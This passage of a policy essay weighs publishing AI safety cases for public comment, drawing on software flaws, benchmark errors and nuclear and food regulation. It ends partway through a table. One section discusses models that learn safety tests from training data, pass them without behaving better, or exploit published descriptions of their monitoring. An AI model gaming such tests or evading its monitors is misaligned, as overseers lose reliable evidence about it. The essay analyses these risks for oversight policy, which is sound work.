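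A doctoral student contributed the faulty code, a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it, and the project released it in March 2012. Two years later, Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw, which became public on 7 April 2014. The people who found it were paid to work on security, while OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

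As serious flaws were coming to light in open code, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). Dirk Hohndel, the chief open source officer at the software company VMware, told eSecurity Planet that Linus' Law still works and that security is a challenge in every development model. He may be right that closed code is no safer, but the argument for public comment also requires that outsiders find errors the developer's own staff would have missed.

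Heartbleed was not unusually slow to surface. GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, found that flaws went undetected for four years on average, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020). That average can include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

Having more contributors doesn't necessarily reduce errors either. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the known security flaws in a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with records of who had changed each file. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a flaw as the rest. Meneely and Williams (2010) extended the analysis to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and again found an association between developer activity and security flaws. This may be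 partly because complicated files attract more developers and contain more mistakes. The developers in these studies were also changing the code, whereas a commenter on a safety case only reads it, so the studies don't measure what readers catch.

AI systems have recently made it much easier to search for flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The code for both programs was public throughout, so the flaws didn't go unnoticed for lack of access. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, which affects how much a developer should publish.

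### Errors planted in medical papers

Nobody knows how many people read the faulty OpenSSL code without noticing the error. Medical editors have planted errors in scientific papers to measure how many readers miss them.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper accepted by the medical journal BMJ and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review noticed two of the eight on average. Asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they caught, and neither did hiding the authors' names from them. This result gives no reason to expect public commenters to find more errors if they have to give their names, though the requirement might discourage abuse.

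Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each paper. In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, or about 29%. The researchers then trained some of them, face to face or with a self-teaching package, but the training helped only slightly.

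These reviewers had relevant expertise, and an editor had personally asked each of them to look for faults, so individual commenters may well find less. Both experiments measured what one person finds, and a group could still do much better if its members noticed different errors.

### Publishing first and checking afterwards

In 2006 the journal Nature tried open comment on papers it was considering. Researchers agreed to post 71 papers online, where anyone could comment while the journal's usual reviewers read them. Of these, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 comments in total, more than half of them on eight papers. Scientists could read the papers for free, but most had little reason to spend time criticising one.

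A much bigger, unplanned test of public checking began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One argument had a wrong plus or minus sign, and two other manuscripts relied on its result. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

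Accounts conflict over who found the error in OpenAI's mathematics papers, so it is unclear whether this is a good example of public scrutiny. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, citing Scientific American. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Both could be partly true, since OpenAI changed 17 manuscripts and different people may have noticed different faults.

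The release also shows how much work publication can create for readers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Across the release, about 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the unchecked majority.

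Mathematics should be close to the best case for outside review because a complete proof, unlike most safety cases, contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Even so, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. If experts treat a badly written safety case the same way, its errors may survive because nobody wants to finish reading it.

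### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 tasks from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. To build the set, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability.

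Eighteen months later, OpenAI concluded that many of the remaining tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. In one, the tests required a new function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

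OpenAI then recommended another public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. Neither group seems to have reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

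OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. When a company's model fails a coding benchmark, the company has a reason to ask whether the test was fair, because it wants a high score. It has less reason to ask when a safety case relies on the model being unable to do something dangerous, since a low score then supports its case. The developer in the invented cyberattack case would be pleased that its model failed 58 of 60 tasks and might never check whether the test had rejected some successful attacks. If 10 of those failures were actually successes, the real score would be 12 out of 60, not 2. An outside reader has more reason to check, but would need to see the tasks and the model's attempts.

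However, publishing test tasks can make the test less reliable. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the models had seen that material in training. If a developer published all 60 cyber tasks for commenters to inspect, future models might learn the answers, and the test would no longer measure what they could do without help.

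### A benchmark that almost nobody could read

Epoch AI, a research organisation, kept most of its FrontierMath problems secret to avoid this. Over 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and other experts reviewed each one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the November announcement, reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI was already paying people who reported mistakes, and planned to expand that programme.

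By October 2025, Epoch AI put its original estimate of FrontierMath's error rate at 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The new version, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

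The early estimate was far too low, perhaps partly because it counted fewer kinds of mistake. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, the second review covered 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems whose answers were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is close to 1 in 20, so the published rate may have counted only wrong answers. The 42% may also include faults less serious than the "fatal" ones.

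| Material | Public? | Who found the errors | How long they stood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL | Yes | A Google engineer and a security company, independently | About two years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | OpenAI, which had created it, with paid engineers | About 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes, for the 731 audited tasks | OpenAI, with AI agents and paid engineers | At least eight months |
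| FrontierMath | Only a few sample problems | Epoch AI, which had created it, with AI assistance | Up to 19 months |
| OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts | Yes | OpenAI or outside experts; accounts conflict | About one day |

Errors in SWE-bench Verified, which is public, lasted about as long as errors in FrontierMath, which is mostly private. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in many ways besides secrecy, and outsiders may have reported individual faults earlier. But making SWE-bench Verified public clearly wasn't enough to get it corrected quickly, even though companies across the industry were using it. The large correction to each benchmark came when an organisation paid for a systematic review.

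### Why ten readers may be little better than three

Suppose each reader has a probability *p* of noticing a particular error, and that one reader's success or failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that a single reader misses the error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* readers miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability

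1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the BMJ reviewers' rate of 29%, five readers would have an 82% chance of finding an error and ten would have a 97% chance. A large audience could also help when spotting an error takes specialised knowledge. If only 1 in 200 readers would notice that the cyberattack test omits phishing, the same formula gives 200 readers a 63% chance of catching it and 1,000 readers a chance of over 99%.

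But readers who share a blind spot don't miss errors independently. If half of the errors are invisible to everyone in the group, and each reader has a 58% chance of finding each of the others, a single reader still finds 29% of all errors on average. Ten readers together find almost all of the visible errors and none of the rest, or about 50% of the total, and a thousand readers would do no better. If the invitation to comment reaches only people who work on AI, the missing phishing test could be one of the errors that none of them can see.

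A similar pattern appears when an AI model makes repeated attempts at hard problems. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted how many problems it solved at least once. A single run solved 29%, which happens to match the BMJ reviewers' rate, so the results can be compared with both calculations.

| Readers or attempts | If all are independent | If half of the errors are invisible | GPT-5's actual result |
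| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| 4 | 75% | 48% | 39% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% | 43% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 50% | 45% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 46% |

Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none of them. But ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run.

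Teams of people also overlap in the problems they solve. systems-analysis.ru describes a contest in which eight teams of mathematics students and experts attempted 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. If the teams' successes had been statistically independent, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them.

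These figures are about solving problems rather than finding mistakes in someone else's argument, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates for safety cases. But they do suggest that a regulator would gain more from a hospital IT manager, a fraud investigator and a statistician than from 30 more AI researchers. Similarly, a thousand people who each ask the same AI model to check a safety case may submit much the same comment. If the developer used that model to draft the safety case, the model may have missed the same errors during drafting.

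### Which of the right conditions does a safety case meet?

Outside scrutiny has worked best where readers could check a claim for themselves, such as whether a sign in a proof is correct or whether a test requires an unmentioned function name. Readers can check some parts of a safety case this way, as the CrowdStrike objection to Google DeepMind's argument showed. They can also look for faulty logic, misquoted research or a claim broader than its evidence, but they can't check in the same way whether a small risk is acceptable.

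Readers also need the evidence, which most safety cases don't adequately provide. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model had seen the answers during training. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers who can't share their evidence even in confidence should make a weaker claim. Their proposal is for conference papers, but a regulator could apply it to safety cases. A developer that refused to let anyone examine its 60 cyber tasks could then report the model's score but not use it to justify a release.

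People also need a reason to look for errors. Security engineers are paid to do it, and OpenAI and Epoch AI paid reviewers to examine their benchmarks. Epoch AI's payments for reported errors were not enough on their own, perhaps because so few people could see the problems. Reviewing a safety case mostly brings a published paper or some attention, which may attract academics and campaigners but not busy IT managers. A developer or regulator could pay for each significant defeater, as software companies pay for security flaws. Cheap AI tools also reduce the effort. OpenAI notes that current models can find benchmark faults that were recently too expensive to look for, and a commenter could use a model to compare every number in a safety case with its source.

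Finally, someone has to correct the error. OpenAI and Epoch AI did so without any legal duty because a benchmark loses its value when researchers stop trusting it, and OpenAI's models were losing points to faulty tests. A developer that corrects its safety case may have to delay a product or admit that it released one on weak grounds. Developers would therefore often have an incentive not to make corrections, so a duty to answer matters more for safety cases than it did for any of these examples.

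## What happened when other safety regulators invited public comment?

British nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to publish their safety cases, take comments from anyone and answer them. In one recent assessment, the designer answered all 73 comments it received over almost four years, but there is no sign that any of them changed the design. In American nuclear licensing, outsiders have a right to a hearing, which is stronger than a right to comment but much harder to use. The European Union lets the public comment on genetically modified foods only after its scientists have finished their assessment.

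### How Britain takes comments on a reactor's safety case

A company that wants to sell a new type of reactor in Britain can ask the regulators to examine the design before anyone chooses a site. In this Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation examines safety and security, while the Environment Agency examines discharges and waste. The Environment Agency's part is formally only advice. A favourable result does not give permission to build, and the operator of each power station still needs permits.

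Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), the designer publishes its safety, security and environmental documents on its own website, adds material for non-technical readers, and posts updates as the documents change. It may withhold trade secrets, sensitive nuclear information and export-controlled information. The public can comment from the start of the second of the assessment's three steps until about four months before the end of the third.

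The designer gives each comment a number, sends the regulators a copy and aims to reply within 30 days. If it leaves something out of a reply for security or commercial reasons, it should explain why. It can argue that a comment is irrelevant, but the regulators decide whether it has to respond. It only has to answer each comment once, so a dissatisfied commenter must submit another. The regulators then use the relevant comments and replies in their own assessment.

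Under this arrangement, the company has to answer, and someone outside the company supervises whether it does. In the hypothetical cyberattack case, a researcher who noticed the missing phishing test would normally get a reply within a month, and a regulator could see whether the reply addressed the researcher's point.

### The comments on the UK HPR1000

The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese reactor design that the state-owned company CGN and the French company EDF hoped to build at Bradwell in Essex. Its assessment ran from January 2017 to early 2022. People could send comments to the designer for most of that time, and the Environment Agency also consulted on its preliminary findings. In the table, the outcome comes from the Environment Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2023), and the details of who responded come from its *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor*.

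| | Comments to the designer | The Environment Agency's consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The designer's published documents | The agency's preliminary findings, excluding safety and security |
| Open | November 2017 to September 2021 | 12 weeks, January to April 2021 |
| Number | 73 | 52, from 18 organisations and 34 individuals |
| Who answered | The designer | The agency, in its decision document |

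The designer of the UK HPR1000 nuclear reactor received fewer than two comments a month. *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, a press release from Bradwell B, the project that planned to build the reactor, described this as similar to the response in earlier assessments.

Many comments were about the need for nuclear power or the plans for Bradwell, which the assessment did not cover. Others were technical. *Common comment themes*, a summary by the designer, General Nuclear System, includes a question about why the reactor had no core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. The company replied that its design floods the space around the vessel to keep the material inside, and referred the commenter to the relevant chapter of its safety report. The summary doesn't mention any change to the design.

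*Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2022), the Environment Agency's decision document, contains the agency's replies to public comments. At an online event, agency staff said that reactors of this kind discharge too little alpha radiation to detect. A participant disagreed and cited a United Nations table of particles released by reactors. The event ran out of time, so the agency answered in writing while the consultation was still open. It explained that the table did not show which radioactive substances the particles contained, and that none of the substances named in the accompanying text emitted alpha radiation.

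As an extra check, the agency then looked at the designer's calculations for the reactor's cooling water and found that alpha activity was about a millionth of the activity from corrosion products. The original finding stood, but the participant had prompted the agency to test it, and anyone can now read the reasoning.

Other comments repeated questions the agency had already asked. One respondent objected that the reactor's estimated discharges were no lower than those of earlier designs, a point the agency had already raised with the designer. Two respondents asked about the choice of air filters. The designer had revised its report on the filters by the time of the decision, but the agency does not say that the comments prompted the revision. Another respondent objected to the becquerel, the international unit of radioactivity, and the agency replied that it needed the unit for its calculations.

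### Why the comments changed so little

When the Environment Agency opened its consultation, it listed six issues that might have to be settled before construction and 45 lesser findings for a future operator to deal with. The designer supplied more information, and the agency closed all six issues. The final decision still had 45 findings. Some of them may have changed, but in its replies on waste, discharges and equipment, the agency did not credit any comment with changing a finding.

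The regulators' own questions probably explain much of this, because their specialists had far more access and had already found many of the problems by the time outsiders commented. The Environment Agency's *Solid radioactive waste spent fuel and disposability for UK HPR1000* refers to query number 1252, about decommissioning records. If the regulators numbered their queries in order, they asked the designer at least 17 times as many questions as the public did. The agency also challenged how the designer had classified an unresolved issue about disposing of spent fuel together with other parts of the reactor core, and the designer changed the classification.

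The consultation also left out the safety and security of the design, the subject on which outside criticism might have mattered most. The agency explained that these were the responsibility of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Anyone with a comment on them had to send it to the designer.

Some comments came too early to get a useful answer. In November 2017, somebody asked how dry storage of spent fuel compared with storage in water. The designer replied that it was still considering the options. It later chose dry storage, but to challenge that choice, the commenter would have had to follow the documents for years and comment again. Comments closed a month before the designer submitted the final version of its documents in October 2021. The agency said that nothing in them affected what it had presented for consultation, but the public had no further chance to check.

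One assessment can't show how the procedure usually works, but the Environment Agency has consulted on other designs. Its consultation on the UK EPR ran for 16 weeks in 2010. The *Summary of decision document for UK ABWR GDA*, by the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales, reports a consultation of nearly 12 weeks in 2016 and 2017. The regulators have also kept the comment process for newer, smaller reactors. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 design* states that the agency considered the relevant comments and the company's responses, but that statement doesn't show whether any comment changed anything.

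### The right to a hearing in American nuclear licensing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone "whose interest may be affected" can ask for a hearing before the government grants, amends or renews a reactor licence. For decades these hearings resembled trials. Opponents could demand documents from the company, question its experts under oath and call their own.

Congress did not clearly require trial-style hearings. The Atomic Energy Act only says "a hearing", as the general counsel of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained to its commissioners in *Re-Examination of the NRC Hearing Process* (Cyr, 1999). The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, chose the trial format in the 1950s because it expected cross-examination to resolve complicated safety questions more fully and increase public confidence. According to a study Cyr cites, the commission also chose it because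 formal hearings helped it defend its objectivity while it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

To get a hearing, a petitioner traditionally has to pass two tests. The first is standing, meaning a personal stake in the decision, which the NRC has generally presumed for people who live within 50 miles of a reactor. The second is an admissible "contention", a specific dispute with the application that matters to the licensing decision and has some support from facts or expert opinion. A letter saying only that reactors are dangerous would fail the second test. These tests keep out vague objections, but also people who can't afford experts and lawyers. The 50-mile presumption wouldn't work for frontier models, which can affect people anywhere.

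A formal objection can change a technical finding, at least for a while. The state of Utah opposed a planned store for used reactor fuel because fighter jets regularly flew nearby. NRC staff had accepted the risk, but in 2003 a licensing board found that the chance of a crash into the site was too high. The company submitted further analysis, and in 2005 the board ruled in its favour. Utah's objection forced the company to make a better case, but Utah had the resources of a state government and its own expert witnesses.

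### Shorter hearings since 2004

Some of the old trial-like hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lasted as long as seven years, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America* (Selya, 2004). By the late 1990s, the NRC expected many applications to renew reactor licences and wanted a faster procedure. Cyr, the NRC's general counsel, advised that the law did not require formal hearings but warned the commissioners that they might lose in court.

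The NRC changed its rules in January 2004. In most reactor cases, the parties had to disclose relevant documents automatically but could no longer demand evidence from each other by the traditional methods. The hearing officer would normally question the witnesses, and a party needed permission to cross-examine them. Public-interest groups sued, with support from the attorneys general of five states, but the court rejected their challenge that December. It found that the new hearings met the Administrative Procedure Act's standards for formal hearings, so it did not decide whether the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings.

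The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* (2026) announced another round of proposed changes in March 2026. Petitioners would have to do more at the outset, including naming the specific legal requirement at issue, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The company would then have to answer the substance of the objection with evidence, whereas previously it could first argue only about admissibility. That could help a well-prepared critic get a real answer sooner, but it would hurt anyone who needed the hearing process to obtain information.

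The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposed hearing rule aims for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, while the legal deadline is 25 months, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Proposed Rule Seeks to Streamline and Accelerate Adjudicatory Proceedings* (2026). The NRC's *Streamlining the NRC’s Contested Hearing Process* argues that hearings can become faster while remaining fair. Pillsbury, a law firm, backs most of the changes, but it told the NRC that deciding standing separately from admissibility would probably cause delay, because an appeal over standing could make the parties restart the next stage.

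In June 2026, the NRC also changed its "mandatory" hearings, which it holds even when nobody contests an application. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) reports that the agency's staff can now conduct them in the style of a public hearing and as close to the proposed site as possible. The change does not apply to contested hearings.

Cyr's memo also describes two American alternatives to a trial that resemble public comment more closely. Since 1989, the NRC has been able to approve a standard reactor design by rule, with an opportunity for an informal hearing. In 1992, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether a site in New Mexico was suitable for disposing of certain radioactive waste. The law ruled out a formal hearing and called for public access to the relevant information, followed by notice and comment.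 Like the pesticide and vehicle laws, it required public comment on a single decision, here about a facility's safety.

### Genetically modified food in the EU

The European Food Safety Authority assesses the safety of a genetically modified food and publishes its scientific opinion without the confidential parts. Under a 2003 regulation, the public then has 30 days to comment. The comments go to the European Commission, which drafts a decision on whether to authorise the food and submits the draft to representatives of the member states.

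The scientists have therefore finished their opinion before the public comments on it, and the comments go to someone else. The Commission must explain any departure from the scientific opinion in its draft decision, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it followed the opinion despite a commenter's objection. National authorities are better placed because they can send the scientists their comments during the assessment. It is unclear how often public comments have led the authority to revise an opinion.

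An AI regulator that copied this timetable would collect comments after its technical staff had made up their minds. If a commenter then pointed out that a cyber test had allowed only one try per task, officials would have to send the safety case back or decide on evidence they knew to be weak. Britain's reactor process avoids this by giving assessors the comments during their assessment.

### Whose comments change agency decisions?

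The best-known statistical evidence comes from American rulemaking. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others.

The study suggests that comments can matter, although it doesn't show that the agencies corrected technical mistakes. Companies may send more useful data, or they may just have more influence. The study covers rules for whole industries, and a decision about one product could work differently. If an AI regulator consulted on a proposed decision, the developer would probably submit the longest and best-informed comment, so the regulator would have to make some effort to hear from others.

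### How a frontier model differs from a reactor

A reactor designer fixes its design at a "design reference point", and the regulators then track any changes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) describes a reactor that should operate for 60 years, so a comment on such a design stays relevant for a long time. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expected its argument about scheming to cover new versions of its model for only four months, and a developer can change a model's safeguards or tools much sooner.

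Nuclear regulators also work from agreed standards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges designs against its published Safety Assessment Principles, and its guides build on international standards. A commenter can therefore point to the principle that a design fails to meet. People who criticise an AI safety case often have to argue first about what the standard should be, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did when they had to supply their own definition of severe harm.

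The most important difference may be that nuclear power has a competent regulator. Britain's nuclear regulators asked so many questions themselves that the public had little left to find, and the regulators could make the designer answer. No American agency reviews frontier models that way before release. Outside readers might therefore find more errors in an AI safety case than they found in the one for the UK HPR1000 reactor, but the company would be under less pressure to correct them.

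The length of these reviews would be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. The UK HPR1000's assessment took five years, and the Environment Agency's 12-week consultation alone was almost as long as the shortest interval between Anthropic's risk reports. But whether or not a release had to wait, a developer could number the comments it receives, reply within 30 days and publish its replies. A regulator could decide which comments the developer was allowed to ignore.

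## Would publication help people who want to misuse or attack AI systems?

Publishing a complete safety case could help people who want to misuse a model, mainly by revealing its test tasks, the details of its safeguards and any weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed. Commenters can do much of their work with just the argument, the thresholds and a fairly detailed summary of the results, which would help most attackers little. The conflict between security and public comment is hardest to avoid when an objection depends on the dangerous details, as it may for biological weapons.

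### What an attacker could learn from a safety case

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could use it to cause harm. Safety cases are prone to this because they have to convince a sceptical reader that the developer's safeguards work. To do that, the developer has to describe what the model could do without the safeguards, how they stop it and how often they fail, and those details could also help an attacker.

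Buhl and colleagues sketch the evidence a safety case might include, and much of it would interest an attacker. Their examples include an evaluation report with the test script, a report by outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how far people could improve the model's capabilities after its release. An attacker could use the script to measure whether a modified model had become more dangerous. The red team's report might contain ideas the attacker hadn't thought of, and the forecast would suggest which improvements were worth trying.

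In the invented cyberattack case, the model solved 2 of 60 tasks. A commenter wants to know how many it solved, how many tries it had and whether the tasks were varied, while an attacker wants to know which two tasks it solved.

A document can also be hazardous even if every fact in it is already public. For example, a developer trying to show that its model doesn't help novices make a biological weapon might collect published research on the steps novices usually fail at. That collection would show a novice which steps to get help with, even if it taught experts nothing new.

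Publishing a harmful passage is also harder to undo than redacting a harmless one, because a company can restore redacted text later but can't retrieve published copies. The British reactor reviews give some support for doubting that public comment finds many important errors. Somebody with that doubt could reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of helping with a biological weapon.

### Published tests in training data

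A published test can also end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to measure, because AI developers train models on text from the internet. OpenAI found that this had happened with SWE-bench Verified.

If models are trained on published details of safety tests, the effect on a safety case depends on the kind of test. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of cyber tasks will score too high, so the developer will overestimate the danger. That may cost the developer money, but it errs on the side of caution. Tests of behaviour can instead lead the developer to underestimate the danger. Suppose a developer gives a model an opportunity to switch off its own monitoring and checks whether it does. A later model trained on descriptions of that test might recognise the situation and score better without behaving any better elsewhere.

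When Google DeepMind open-sourced the tests in its safety case on scheming, it made the evidence easier for outsiders to examine, but also made the tests available for training later models, including other companies' models. Descriptions of safeguards raise a similar concern, because a model capable of scheming could use a description of how its developer monitors it. A public comment process would add to this material. Comments about what a monitoring system might miss would suggest ways to evade it, and anyone gathering training data from the web could collect them.

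Developers can filter test material out of their training data, and some tests include a unique string of characters so that filters can find them. But a filter that looks for the string will miss a news article that describes the test in different words. Publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest secret, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, is more reliable, although very few people can then check the secret tasks for mistakes.

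### Why security engineers distrust secrecy

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The principle is practical because an army that sends thousands of cipher machines into the field will probably lose one, and it can't quickly redesign the rest, but it can change the key every day.

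Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a protection works. Cryptographers widely reject it as a main defence, though concealment can add some protection to a system that is already strong.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design. A developer could test a safety case against this standard before publication by giving its red team the full, unredacted text and asking the team to defeat the safeguards. If a capable team failed, publishing the text would probably add little risk. If it succeeded, the safeguards would depend at least partly on secrecy, and the developer could disclose that fact without explaining how the team defeated them. Commenters could then ask what would happen if an employee leaked the design.

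However, Kerckhoffs was telling engineers how to design a system, and his principle doesn't require them to publish the design. It also assumes that the system has a key, and nothing in a language model's safeguards clearly corresponds to one. Secret test tasks are perhaps the nearest equivalent, since a developer can replace them if they leak. But experts have to write the replacements, which takes far more work than changing a key.

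Software security also has a procedure for handling dangerous discoveries, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to work quickly.

A comment process for safety cases would need a similar arrangement, because some comments would be more dangerous than the document they criticise. If a researcher found a way past a filter, she could send the details privately to the developer and a regulator, and post only a notice that she had reported a weakness. The developer would answer in public once it had repaired the filter. Somebody would have to enforce a deadline, because otherwise the developer could avoid answering by leaving the filter unrepaired.

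### Where the comparison with software fails

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined how AI researchers had borrowed these ideas from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

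OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could do it. One of them criticised OpenAI for delaying the model's full release by several months, when software flaws are often disclosed after only about a month. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and eventually released it in full. The team argued that attackers could build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

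Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were too quick to apply lessons from software. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can use it. Publication matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A company's safety case may be of little use to a foreign intelligence service, which may not need it, or to a person with no training, who may not understand it.

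Publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. The published description is then of much less use to attackers. A description of how to make a dangerous virus stays useful to them, because scientists may need years to develop a vaccine and still have none for HIV.

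Shevlane and Dafoe found a similar problem with locks. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was replacing the whole system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

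The safeguards on an AI model are somewhere between these cases. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can change a filter for all of them at once, as a website owner can, which is a good reason to disclose weaknesses after repairing them. But a new filter may not fully remove a weakness in how the model itself works, and the developer can't update copies that people have downloaded. Attackers also keep whatever they have already obtained from the model. A software maker can still patch a flaw that attackers learned about this way, but no patch exists for help with a pathogen.

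Knowledge about defences can also help attackers. Grover's developers used the model both to write fake articles and to detect them. When they removed the fakes it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many more of them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make detection systems freely available. The same argument applies to giving the public a copy of the filter an AI company uses to block requests about weapons, but not to disclosing that the filter exists and how often it fails.

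They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction" of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. This applies only partly to safety cases. They were writing about research that people can use directly, such as methods, code and trained models, while much of a safety case is argument. They considered only the effects on security, and noted that openness also helps outsiders hold laboratories accountable. They also concentrated on deliberate misuse. If the danger is an unintended fault in the model, they write, a key solution is to fix the model, and readers who find the fault can help with that.

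Shevlane and Dafoe cite an analysis of whether governments should publish weaknesses in nuclear power plants, which found that the answer depends partly on whether the government can use openness to find and fix further weaknesses. The same condition strengthens the argument for requiring developers to answer comments, because a developer that publishes a weakness and then ignores suggested repairs informs attackers while helping defenders very little.

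### Which parts could a developer publish?

The table applies these considerations to the parts of a safety case. The entries are inferences, and the right treatment would vary with the subject.

| Part of the safety case | Does a commenter need it? | Would an attacker gain from it? | Possible treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure of the argument | Yes, to find faulty reasoning | Very little | Publish |
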